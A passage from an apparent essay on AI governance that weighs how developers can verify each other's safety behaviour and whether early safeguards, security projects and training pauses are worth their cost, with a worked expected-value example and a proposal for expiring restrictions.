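| Outside enforcement | Proof of a violation that the enforcer will accept | How much the violation increased the danger |

For several of these designs, developers need better evidence about each other's behaviour more than they need a precise threshold. Capability scores alone don't provide this evidence. For example, a developer can't tell from a rival's score of 60 whether the rival has secured its weights or secretly started a larger training run.

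### If danger is far away

The main objection to acting early is that much of the effort may be wasted. If dangerous models are ten years away, a company could spend years maintaining safeguards it doesn't need, while patients wait longer for medicines that better AI might have helped discover. The safeguards could also become obsolete before the danger arrives. Pachocki himself expects the main methods of auditing models' alignment to become less reliable, so a company that spends heavily on them now may have to replace them.

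The cost of acting early is also real. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The strength of the objection depends on what the company does early. Suppose finishing a security project a year sooner would cost an extra $10 million, and a theft during that year would cost $1 billion. Finishing early is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that had more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. A pause that costs $5 billion isn't worthwhile if it only prevents a $1 billion loss. But if it might prevent a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion, society benefits as long as the pause lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. The company would still lose money, so it might not pause without an agreement or a law.

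A developer that acts early can also find flaws in its safeguards by trying them out on weaker models, when mistakes are less dangerous. Early sacrifices may encourage others to follow, as early payments seemed to do in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can limit the waste from acting early by starting with measures that will probably remain useful, such as isolating training systems from the internet. They can also put an expiry date on more burdensome restrictions, so that these lapse unless the parties renew them. Sceptics would sign more readily, but once the date arrived, the people who wanted to keep a restriction would again have to prove that it was needed.
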